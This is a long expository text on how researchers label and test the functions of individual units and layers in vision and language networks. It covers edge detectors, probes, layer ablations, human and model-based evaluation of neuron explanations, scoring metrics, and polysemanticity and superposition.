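The first row shows no edge units because Network Dissection's list of concepts has no entry for edges. Raters accepted 44 percent of the colour labels in that row, 26 percent of the texture labels and neither of the object labels. Edge labels are also missing from the scores that MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, published for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Only 13 of the 96 first-layer units passed the method's low cut-off, with labels such as "veined", "red" and "sky". Another 26 units best matched "striped", "lined" or "banded", but all scored below the cut-off. Many of these 26 are probably what people call edge detectors.

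*Shape or Texture* (2021) estimates, without using a list of concepts, what share of a layer's dimensions encodes an object's shape and what share encodes its texture. For AlexNet's first layer, the estimates are 17 percent for shape and 35 percent for texture. The edge filters in that layer respond to the stripes and grain within a surface as well as to outlines, although people easily assume that such filters mainly encode shape.

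*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) found oriented filters, which have a preferred angle, at every layer of AlexNet. The shape of the filters therefore does not distinguish the first layer from later ones. The fit to the paper's mathematical model seemed to improve in deeper layers. Filters after the first layer take activation maps from earlier units as input, so their stripes need not correspond to edges in the photograph.

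A list of what units respond to can also understate how much information the layer as a whole retains. *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (Badger, 2022) started from random pixels and adjusted them until a layer of ResNet50 gave nearly the same activations as it did for a photograph of a Dalmatian. The early layers yielded an almost perfect copy of the photograph. The copies kept the dog's exact pattern of spots through the third group of layers, but showed a different pattern at the fourth. Activations that contained only edges would not allow such an accurate copy. The early layers of an untrained network also retained most of the picture, so the accuracy of the early copies is partly a result of having many filters and little compression.

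### Can a single unit detect edges?

Le and Kayal (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They say they can prove that the first convolutional layer cannot represent edges properly. Whether this contradicts the usual label depends on how they define an edge.

The test uses colour patches of five by five pixels. In an edge patch, a diagonal divides two areas that differ clearly in at least two of the three colour channels. Either area may be brighter in any channel. The other patches are random noise. A unit passes if some threshold on its output separates the edge patches from the noise.

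In a simpler version of the problem, one unit must score an edge and the same edge with its sides swapped above a threshold, but not a uniform patch. No choice of weights makes this possible. Before the rectifier, a unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so its total for the average of two patches is the average of their totals. The average of the two edges is a uniform patch, so if both edges score above the threshold, the uniform patch does too. The hand-worked filter from the first section, for example, gives totals of 3 and −3 for the edges and 0 for the uniform patch. The rectifier doesn't help, because it never puts a lower total above a higher one.

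Le and Kayal's own proof has the same structure. They take the difference in average brightness between the two halves of a patch in red, green and blue, and treat the three differences as coordinates. Noise patches cluster around zero, while edges lie outside the cluster in many directions. One unit can only divide this space with a flat plane, and no flat plane can separate the cluster from all the edges. The proof requires a difference in all three colours, whereas the description of the test requires two, but the argument works either way.

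The proof relies on two demanding assumptions, that an edge detector must respond to edges of any colour in either direction, and that a single unit must do this alone. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel called simple would not qualify under the first assumption, since they responded to an edge only when its dark side was in a particular place. The difficulty disappears if several units can work together. In Le and Kayal's experiment, a single unit was still at chance (50 percent accuracy) after 1,000 training steps, while a small network with three first-layer filters and an output layer reached 99.9 percent. So the proof rules out a general edge detector in any single first-layer unit, but the first layer can still supply everything the next layer needs to build one.

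Le and Kayal then tested a trained VGG-16 on edges in random colours at different angles. The best first-layer unit separated edges from noise with only about 56 percent accuracy, and the best second-layer unit with 60 to 63 percent. In the third layer, the best unit reached between 87 and 98 percent, depending on the angle. These are upper limits, because they chose each unit's threshold using the test images. Colour may not fully explain the low first-layer figures, because the filters in that layer cover only three by three pixels, and a patch of noise that small often contains a strong contrast by chance.

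The more telling experiment replaced the first layer with units designed to detect edges regardless of colour:

$$a=b+\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,\bigl|\,w\cdot(p_c-\bar p_c)\,\bigr|$$

Here $p_c$ holds the pixels of one colour channel, $\bar p_c$ is their average, $\alpha_c$ is a weight for that channel, and all three channels share the filter $w$. Subtracting the average removes the overall brightness, and the absolute value makes the direction of the edge irrelevant.

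On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the ordinary network got 82.8 percent right and the one with edge units 77.5 percent. When Le and Kayal turned the test images into negatives, the ordinary network fell to 32.7 percent and the other only to 76.3 percent. The second result was expected, because the edge units are insensitive to negatives by design. The ordinary network's fall suggests that its first layer passes on more than the position and strength of edges, since negatives have edges in the same places.

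### Does the network need the filters it learns?

Gabor filters appear regularly in trained networks, but deep networks can classify CIFAR-10 images with almost the same accuracy without them. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, showed this by giving the first layer random filters and keeping them fixed while the rest of the network trained. The later layers compensated by learning different weights.

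A later layer can build an edge filter from fixed filters that don't look like one, as long as the rectifier has not already removed the values it needs. For example, if two filters have rows (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 1), the first minus twice the second is (−1, 0, 1), the filter from the worked example. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) set all the filters that cover several positions to random values, left them untrained, and trained everything else, including the steps that combine channels at one position. Accuracy fell by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points in networks that could mix the filters' outputs directly in this way, such as ResNet-50, and by at least 16 points in networks that could not.

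Other experiments found larger losses. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) trained only the final classifier on top of random filters, using CIFAR-10. With one convolutional layer, random filters reached 66.5 percent accuracy and learned ones 68.1, but with three layers the figures were 74.8 and 89.3. On the much larger ImageNet, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers were random and was close to chance with three. The network with three random layers never began to improve, so at least part of that drop was a failure of training. Random first-layer filters therefore seem to be an adequate substitute for learned ones when enough trainable layers follow and training goes well. These experiments do not show that a network that has already learned edge filters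 could do without them.

To investigate why networks keep learning these filters if they are not necessary, Chowers and Weiss compared how strongly each network's first layer as a whole responds to coarse, medium and fine patterns. Trained networks consistently responded most to medium ones. The same profile appeared when the researchers assigned the training images to categories at random, which left no real object categories to learn. The profiles of these networks and normally trained ones had a correlation between 0.90 and 0.96.

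For a simplified network without rectifiers, they derived a formula for the response $e_i$ to pattern $i$. Leaving out constants and a small term for the starting weights, it is

$$e_i\propto\frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the pattern occurs in the training images, $\eta$ is the size of each training step and $t$ is the number of steps. Image categories do not appear in it, because the derivation assumes that they are uncorrelated with individual patterns. After very long training the response approaches $1/\lambda_i$, so the filters respond least to the patterns that are most common. This process, called *whitening*, removes the similarity between neighbouring pixels. In real networks the formula's correlation with the measured profiles was 0.9 or higher, and the whitening was partial. The correlation between image positions ten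 pixels apart was above 0.5 for raw colours and about 0.2 after the first layer.

"Partly removes the redundancy between neighbouring pixels" may therefore be a better label for the first layer than "detects edges". It describes the whole layer and explains the choice of filters in terms of the statistics of photographs and the training method. However, it does not identify what any one unit does, because many different sets of filters have the same profile, including some that don't look like edges.

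### Reading a property from a layer

For deeper layers nobody can print the filters, and a count of unit labels ignores information that is spread over many units. The usual alternative is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes all the layer's activations as input and learns to predict a chosen property. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe computes a score for each possible answer:

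$$s=Wh+b$$

Training the probe changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network. A probe can detect edges in both directions even when no single unit does. Suppose a layer contains the hand-worked filter and its negative. After the rectifier, their activations are 3 and 0 for a dark-to-light edge, 0 and 3 for its reversal, and 0 and 0 for a uniform patch. Adding the two activations separates both edges from the uniform patch.

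Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*. They trained probes at different depths of two ImageNet classifiers to predict the same categories as the network itself, and the probes' error fell steadily with depth. The later layers put the information relevant to the category into a form that a weighted sum can use. They add no information about the photograph, since everything they compute comes from the same pixels. A successful probe shows only that a property is easy to extract from a layer, which leaves open whether the network uses that property.

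A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model encodes parts of speech. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary category, so that "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4. The layer cannot encode these categories, because the researcher invented them after the model was trained. A probe that does well on the control task must have memorized each word's category. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

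Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe and a larger probe with a hidden layer were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one was far better at memorizing the arbitrary categories. Its accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer seemed best for parts of speech also depended on the measure. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate, while those on its second were considerably more selective.

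### Do layers have separate jobs?

Any label for a layer assumes that the layer does something distinct. Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested this by deleting layers from trained networks. In VGG, a plain sequence of layers, removing one reduced accuracy to about chance. In a residual network, removing one block of layers usually made little difference. Such a block adds its output to its input,

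$$x_{k+1}=x_k+f_k(x_k)$$

so deleting $f_k$ leaves $x_k$ to pass on unchanged. The exceptions were mainly the blocks that shrink the activation maps. Swapping blocks also caused only a gradual loss. This would be surprising if each block depended on a finished product from the one before, as the sequence from edges to textures to parts suggests.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer reset one layer at a time to the weights it had before training. Some layers were critical, and resetting them ruined the network. Others could be reset with almost no loss of accuracy, although giving them new random weights generally did serious damage, apparently because the rest of the network had adapted to their original starting weights. A label for such a layer may describe real responses, but training the layer contributed little to them.

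The best-known dispute over layer labels concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick (2019) gave probes a weighted mixture of all BERT's layers and computed which depth each task relied on most. On average, the tasks followed the order used in older language software: parts of speech, grammatical structure, named entities, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. But Tenney and colleagues also showed individual sentences in which a higher-level answer settled first and a lower-level one changed afterwards.

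In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not establish the separation into stages. Their own probe also took account of a word's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random starting point, and they found stronger regularities in these than in depth. They disputed that the layer number best explains where BERT encodes linguistic structure, but not that BERT encodes it. Because probe results depend so much on the probe's design, the average order is weak evidence for calling any one BERT layer "syntactic".

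Research on newer language models has mostly moved from labelling single layers to describing broad stages. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. The models depended much more on the first layers than on the middle ones. The researchers hypothesised four stages that blend gradually into one another: joining fragments of words into larger units, building up features, collecting evidence for possible next words, and sharpening the final prediction.

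The middle layers are not interchangeable, however. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun et al., 2024) found that models tolerated skipping or reordering some middle layers, but failed badly when copies of one middle layer replaced all the others. Reordering hurt performance more on mathematics and reasoning than on other tasks. The middle layers seem to share a format but do different work. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found little sign that deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. Layers in a shallow and a deep model corresponded best when they were at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deep model does similar work in smaller steps. A label for layer 20 would therefore not apply to layer 20 of a model with twice as many layers.

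Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all the others, also show a progression across layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Teresa Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) labelled the units of these networks automatically and found mostly colours and textures in early layers and more specific objects and animals in later ones. The number of different concepts per layer also rose with depth, so a single label describes less of a deeper layer. Further training on a particular task usually reduced the number of concepts and shifted them towards that task, so a layer's label can become inaccurate even if the architecture stays the same.

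## Does a label predict when the unit responds?

A useful label lets someone who has never seen a unit's activations predict which new inputs will activate it. Researchers have tested labels by asking people and language models to make these predictions. The results depend heavily on the choice of inputs, because a label can correctly describe a unit's strongest responses but be wrong about most of the others.

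### What the strongest responses leave out

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 images, 100 of which show a dog, and labels a unit "dog". The unit fires on 200 of the images, meaning its activation exceeds a chosen threshold.

| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Image shows a dog | 90 | 10 |
| Image shows no dog | 110 | 9,790 |

The unit's 20 strongest responses are all to dogs, so the label looks perfect to anyone who checks only those. The label also predicts the unit's response to dog images well, since the unit fires on 90 of the 100. But more than half of the unit's firings are on images without dogs, and the label doesn't explain what causes them.

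Two standard measures capture the difference. If the label is a prediction that the unit fires on dogs and on nothing else, its *precision* is the share of dog images on which the unit does fire, 90 percent. Its *recall* is the share of firings that the label accounts for, 45 percent. (People who think of the unit as a detector of dogs swap the two names. Such a detector finds 90 percent of the dogs and is right 45 percent of the time when it fires.) The *F1 score* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure that is high only if both are:

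$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 0.90\times 0.45}{0.90+0.45}=0.60$$

Plain accuracy is almost useless here because the unit is usually inactive. The label agrees with the unit on 9,880 of the 10,000 images, or 98.8 percent, but a label that fits none of the images, such as "unicorn", would still score 98 percent.

The threshold matters too. If the researcher raises it until only the 20 strongest responses count as firing, the label accounts for every firing, but the unit now fires on only 20 of the 100 dogs.

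### Can people predict a unit's response?

People can guess some answers without any explanation, so a fair test needs a comparison group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference it makes:

$$P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

In the best-known experiments of this kind, people saw pictures instead of written labels. These experiments therefore test the evidence people use to write labels, and a label of one or two words probably contains less information than the pictures.

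*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of units in InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The references were either photographs or feature visualizations. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. Ten participants chose correctly on 92 percent of trials with photographs and 82 percent with feature visualizations, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they were close to chance.

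A second experiment with 23 participants repeated the finding. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who did not, and units that the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones. The number of reference images mattered more. When participants saw only one strongly activating image per unit, which is all that many publications show, accuracy fell to 73 percent for photographs and 64 percent for visualizations.

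Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible. One of the two new photographs came from the very top of the unit's activation range and the other from the very bottom, so a participant could succeed with only a vague idea of what the unit responds to.

The same group then tested a finer distinction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). Participants saw two copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. This should be easy for someone who knows whether the unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face, and supporters of feature visualization had presented such distinctions as the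 method's main advantage.

Participants were right on 60 percent of trials without reference images and on 66 or 67 percent with nine of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the references were visualizations, photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important patch. Choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered, a rule that uses no information about the unit, was right 63 percent of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the paid participants, so carelessness does not explain the result. However, the covering patch had a fixed size and shape and could not always cover exactly the part of the image that drove the unit.

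*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that larger networks were not easier to understand, although they have more units to divide the work among. The study used the easier, two-photograph task to compare nine networks with between 6.8 and 89 million weights, some trained on about one million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as references, participants scored about 80 percent for every network. None of the newer networks was easier than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder.

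The more important result is that accuracy dropped when participants chose between two slightly less extreme photographs. Instead of the most extreme images in the dataset, the researchers used ones starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In the example with 10,000 images, that is roughly the hundredth strongest response, well inside the 200 firings. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with feature visualizations. Units that had been easy before did not reliably stay easy. The researchers checked whether the strongest activations formed a separate group, which would have made the harder task unfair, but the activations tapered off smoothly.

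### Feature visualizations that mislead

Feature visualizations did worse than photographs in the first of these experiments and no better in the second. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) deliberately built networks that produce misleading visualizations, which showed how badly the method can fail.

They started with a trained InceptionV1 and added a few units. One of these, $E$, is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that appears during feature visualization. The two are easy to tell apart at every stage of the optimization. Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ the activation of one that responds to doughnuts. With a very large constant $k$, the added units can compute

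$$B=\max(0,\;D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\;F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, $E=1$, so the large constant pushes $B$ to zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, $E=0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers whenever the input is a photograph, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. With a small change, the researchers made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method needed no classifier and gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

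Ordinary networks may also process photographs and optimized images differently, though nobody suspects that they contain such a device. To check, Geirhos and colleagues ran feature visualizations of InceptionV1's last-layer units, each of which stands for a known category, back through the network. They compared the activations in every earlier layer with those for photographs of the same category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were only about as similar as those for photographs of unrelated categories. The similarity rose only in the last third.

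They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images. This is fair for the earlier layers, though the evidence comes only from visualizations of last-layer units. An optimized image could still contain the right pattern for a unit but excite it through unusual processing in earlier layers.

They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows which images produce these two values. If they guess 0.5 for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than 0.5. No other guess guarantees a smaller error, because functions with the same two extremes can have very different values elsewhere. Knowing that the function is a neural network does not help. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out useful visualizations of the networks that people train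 in practice. The researchers recommend using feature visualizations to come up with hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### A pattern that changes with the dataset

Real inputs can also mislead, because a unit's top examples may suggest different labels in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia dataset, the unit's top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

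Two annotators then read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a unit had selected them. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the lists from units, but in only 14 percent of the lists of random sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but a unit had on average 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the units in the layer. The annotators found patterns in 82 percent of the lists of strongest examples for these directions, slightly more than for the units. A convincing pattern among a unit's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit means anything in particular.

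Bolukbasi and colleagues trace most of the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences at the far end of a region in any direction usually have something in common, but what they share may differ between datasets. A pattern found in one dataset therefore doesn't establish what the direction means. Researchers should test a label on several datasets, including some that they didn't use to choose it.

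### Using a language model to make the predictions

Human participants are too expensive for testing every unit in a large network. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 both write the labels and test them. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text with the unit's activation beside each token (a word or fragment of a word) and writes a short explanation of what activates the unit.
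2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some passages, and estimates the unit's activation on each token. This step is the *simulation*.
3. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the real activations.

If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the estimate, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

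It is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the activations and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the project released explanations for all 307,200 units and acknowledges that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Only about 1,700 of the released explanations scored 0.8 or higher.

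In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of these best explanations more strictly. To measure precision, they had a language model list words that fitted each explanation, put the words into sentences, and checked whether the unit activated. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit and checked whether these fitted the explanation. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One unit labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. They counted any activation above zero as a response, so an explanation that describes only a unit's strong responses would have low recall.

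These explanations could score above 0.8 in simulation because of how the earlier test chose its passages. It used ten, five of them containing the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The same choice would make the "dog" label look excellent. All five top images show dogs. The label and the unit disagree on only 120 of the 10,000 images, so the chance that five random images contain no disagreement is

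$$(1-0.012)^5\approx 0.94$$

In other words, a test on ten images would usually find nothing wrong with a label that misses 55 percent of the unit's firings.

Simulation is also expensive, because the model has to make an estimate for every token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes simulation's main successor, Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, as about 150 times cheaper. Delphi uses openly available models and asks them simpler questions. In *detection*, the model reads an explanation and a passage and answers whether any part of the passage fits the explanation. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model answers whether those tokens fit.

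Researchers now use such scores to compare whole sets of labels, but Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a method can score highly while ignoring the explanation. Chen studied the fuzzing results that the public website Neuronpedia stores for 500 entries in a dictionary learned from the activations of GPT-2 small. The software that built the tests had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the entry and 3.6 in passages that did not. A rule that only counted marked tokens had an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

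The counting rule relied on knowing in advance how many marks the non-activating passages had. A version without this information still beat the language models on 500 new entries, by 0.902 to 0.844. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of labels are wrong. But the absolute scores are hard to interpret, because 0.84 means little if a rule that never reads the explanation can reach 0.97.

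Explanations did help in a test without these clues. Chen cut passages at random places in ordinary text and had a different model estimate the activations for 49 entries. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

### Which scores fall when a label is wrong?

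By 2025, researchers were testing labels in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all of these tests compare two lists of numbers. One list holds the unit's activation on every input, and the other records whether the concept in the label is present. The tests differ in which inputs they use, who or what decides whether the concept is present, whether the lists cover whole inputs or single pixels and tokens, and which formula compares the lists.

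An example in the paper shows why the formula matters. A unit fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so the right label is "pet". Both "pet" and "animal" have perfect recall, because every image on which the unit fires shows a pet, which is also an animal. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, because the unit fires on every image that shows one of these. Only "pet" has a perfect score on intersection over union, the overlap measure from Network Dissection.

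Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The *missing labels test* marks the concept as absent from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The *extra labels test* marks the concept as present in random inputs that lack it, until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too general. Either change makes a good label worse, so its score on a sound measure should fall.

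Applying both changes to the "dog" example gives these average results:

| Measure | Original label | Half of the dogs removed | 100 random images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| F1 score | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Intersection over union | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Precision does not change when half of the dogs lose their label, and recall rises slightly when random images count as dogs. Accuracy falls so little that the drop would be easy to overlook, and for rarer concepts the drop almost disappears. The last three measures clearly fall in both columns.

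The researchers ran the checks on 18 measures, using simulated units and units from vision and language models. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the test. Only five passed: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity (which compares the directions of the two lists), and the area under the precision-recall curve (which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds).

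Several popular tests of labels failed. Asking people whether a label fits the images that activate a unit most strongly, as was done to rate Network Dissection's labels, in effect measures recall and so favours labels that are too general. Even correlation failed the extra labels test when half of the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, which is how Bills and colleagues had chosen their passages.

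Tests that use generated pictures have the opposite bias. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will excite it as reliably as pictures of dogs in general, so "poodle" can score as well as "dog". Both measures in the *CoSy* benchmark failed the missing labels test for this reason. LINE's large lead over other methods was on one of these measures, so it doesn't show that LINE's labels are broad enough.

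Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also tested the formulas on units whose correct label they already knew, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. They measured how consistently each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and intersection over union each averaged 0.81, and correlation computed on the biased choice of inputs averaged 0.66.

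### Comparing the labelling methods

A companion study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), replaced the usual human ratings of top images with an estimate of the correlation over all the validation images in ImageNet. Paying three people to check every image for one label would have cost about $600. A small random sample would not be enough, because most concepts are rare. In the "dog" example, ninety random images would contain about one dog.

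The researchers therefore sampled more of the images that activated the unit, and more of those that SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, rated as likely to contain the concept. They then gave less weight to images that were more likely to be sampled, so that the result still estimated the correlation over the full set. They also allowed for mistakes by the paid raters, who were wrong about 13 percent of the time in a trial run. These changes brought the cost down to 72 cents per label, with two raters checking 90 images.

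The study compared five methods on 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. Four of them appeared above, and the fifth, INVERT, picks its label from the categories of an annotated dataset. Each method could use only one concept per unit. The first two columns below use only the ratings to determine what each image shows. The average also includes a second analysis that combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimates.

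| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Average over both analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Linear explanations ranked first for both networks, even though the methods based on large language models can write much more detailed labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that those labels were too specific because the language models focused on the strongest activations, and that the labels varied more in quality from unit to unit. Of the five methods, only linear explanations were designed to fit the whole range of activations.

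The design may also have helped linear explanations, because SigLIP both supplied their labels and guided the choice of images. They still came first when only the ratings were used to determine what was in each image, but their lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 was then small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. The study covers only late layers, and raters without specialist knowledge may have favoured simple labels.

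All of these correlations are low. Squaring the correlation for the best method shows that its labels account for about 4 percent of the variation in activation. Rater errors lower this figure somewhat. So does comparing a yes-or-no concept with a continuous activation, since even a correct label cannot predict whether a unit will respond more strongly to one dog than to another.

Part of the shortfall comes from allowing only one concept per label. One test used SigLIP's estimates instead of human ratings to score a version of linear explanations based on ImageNet categories. On ResNet-50, the correlation rose from 0.18 with one concept per unit to 0.29 with several (4.4 on average).

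## Does a single unit have a single job?

A label that names several concepts predicts a unit's activation better than a label limited to one, which suggests that many units respond to more than one thing. The standard example is unit 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1. The images that activate it most strongly include cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, presented this unit and rejected the idea that it was detecting something cats and cars have in common. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input is called *polysemantic*.

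In October 2026, Cammarata took back that conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The disagreement matters for every label in the earlier sections, because if most units are polysemantic, a label like "dog heads" names at best one of several things a unit responds to, and those things may be unrelated.

Unlike 4e:55, some units in InceptionV1 appeared to have only one job. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 study of the network's units that detect curved lines, found that they had no meaningful second function. Edges and angles excited them weakly, but only as a by-product of how the network computes curves.

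### Three features in two units

The leading explanation for polysemantic units has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature across overlapping sets of units. Two units are enough to show how this could work. Suppose they have to represent three features, and that their activations can be negative:

| Image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
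|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 |

Drawn as arrows, the three rows each have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. A unit in the next layer can detect cats by using the cat row as its weights. It computes 0.5 times the first activation plus 0.87 times the second, which gives 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a flower. The rectifier turns the negative totals into zero, so this unit responds only to cats, even though neither of its inputs responds only to cats.

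Features stored this way interfere with each other when they appear together. An image with both a cat and a car produces the activations (1, 0), and the next layer detects each of them at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that seldom occur together. It also works better with more units, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and such directions interfere very little.

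In this example, unit 1 responds equally to cats and cars, so "cats or cars" is an accurate label for its positive activations. But swapping the car and flower rows would give a network that works just as well, in which unit 1 responds to cats and flowers. So a researcher can't learn anything from the label about how the network treats cats and cars. The researcher would have to look at both units together to find the cat feature.

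A unit can be polysemantic without superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how this can happen, and the simplest case needs only two features. Suppose a cat produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) in two units and a car produces (0.71, −0.71). Both excite the first unit because the features don't line up with the units. But there are as many units as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other.

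### Are units special directions?

Turning the axes 45 degrees would remove the confusion in the last example. Why, then, should researchers expect features to line up with units at all? *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that the units of one layer are the inputs to the next, so each might be a meaningful variable for the computation that follows. But the next layer can read any weighted sum of units as easily as a single unit.

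Bau and colleagues tested this in their Network Dissection study. They took the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places and applied a random rotation $Q$ to its list of activations $h$. Each entry in the new list $Qh$ is a mixture of all the original units. No information is lost, because a next layer with weights $W$ could undo the rotation exactly:

$$(WQ^{-1})(Qh)=Wh$$

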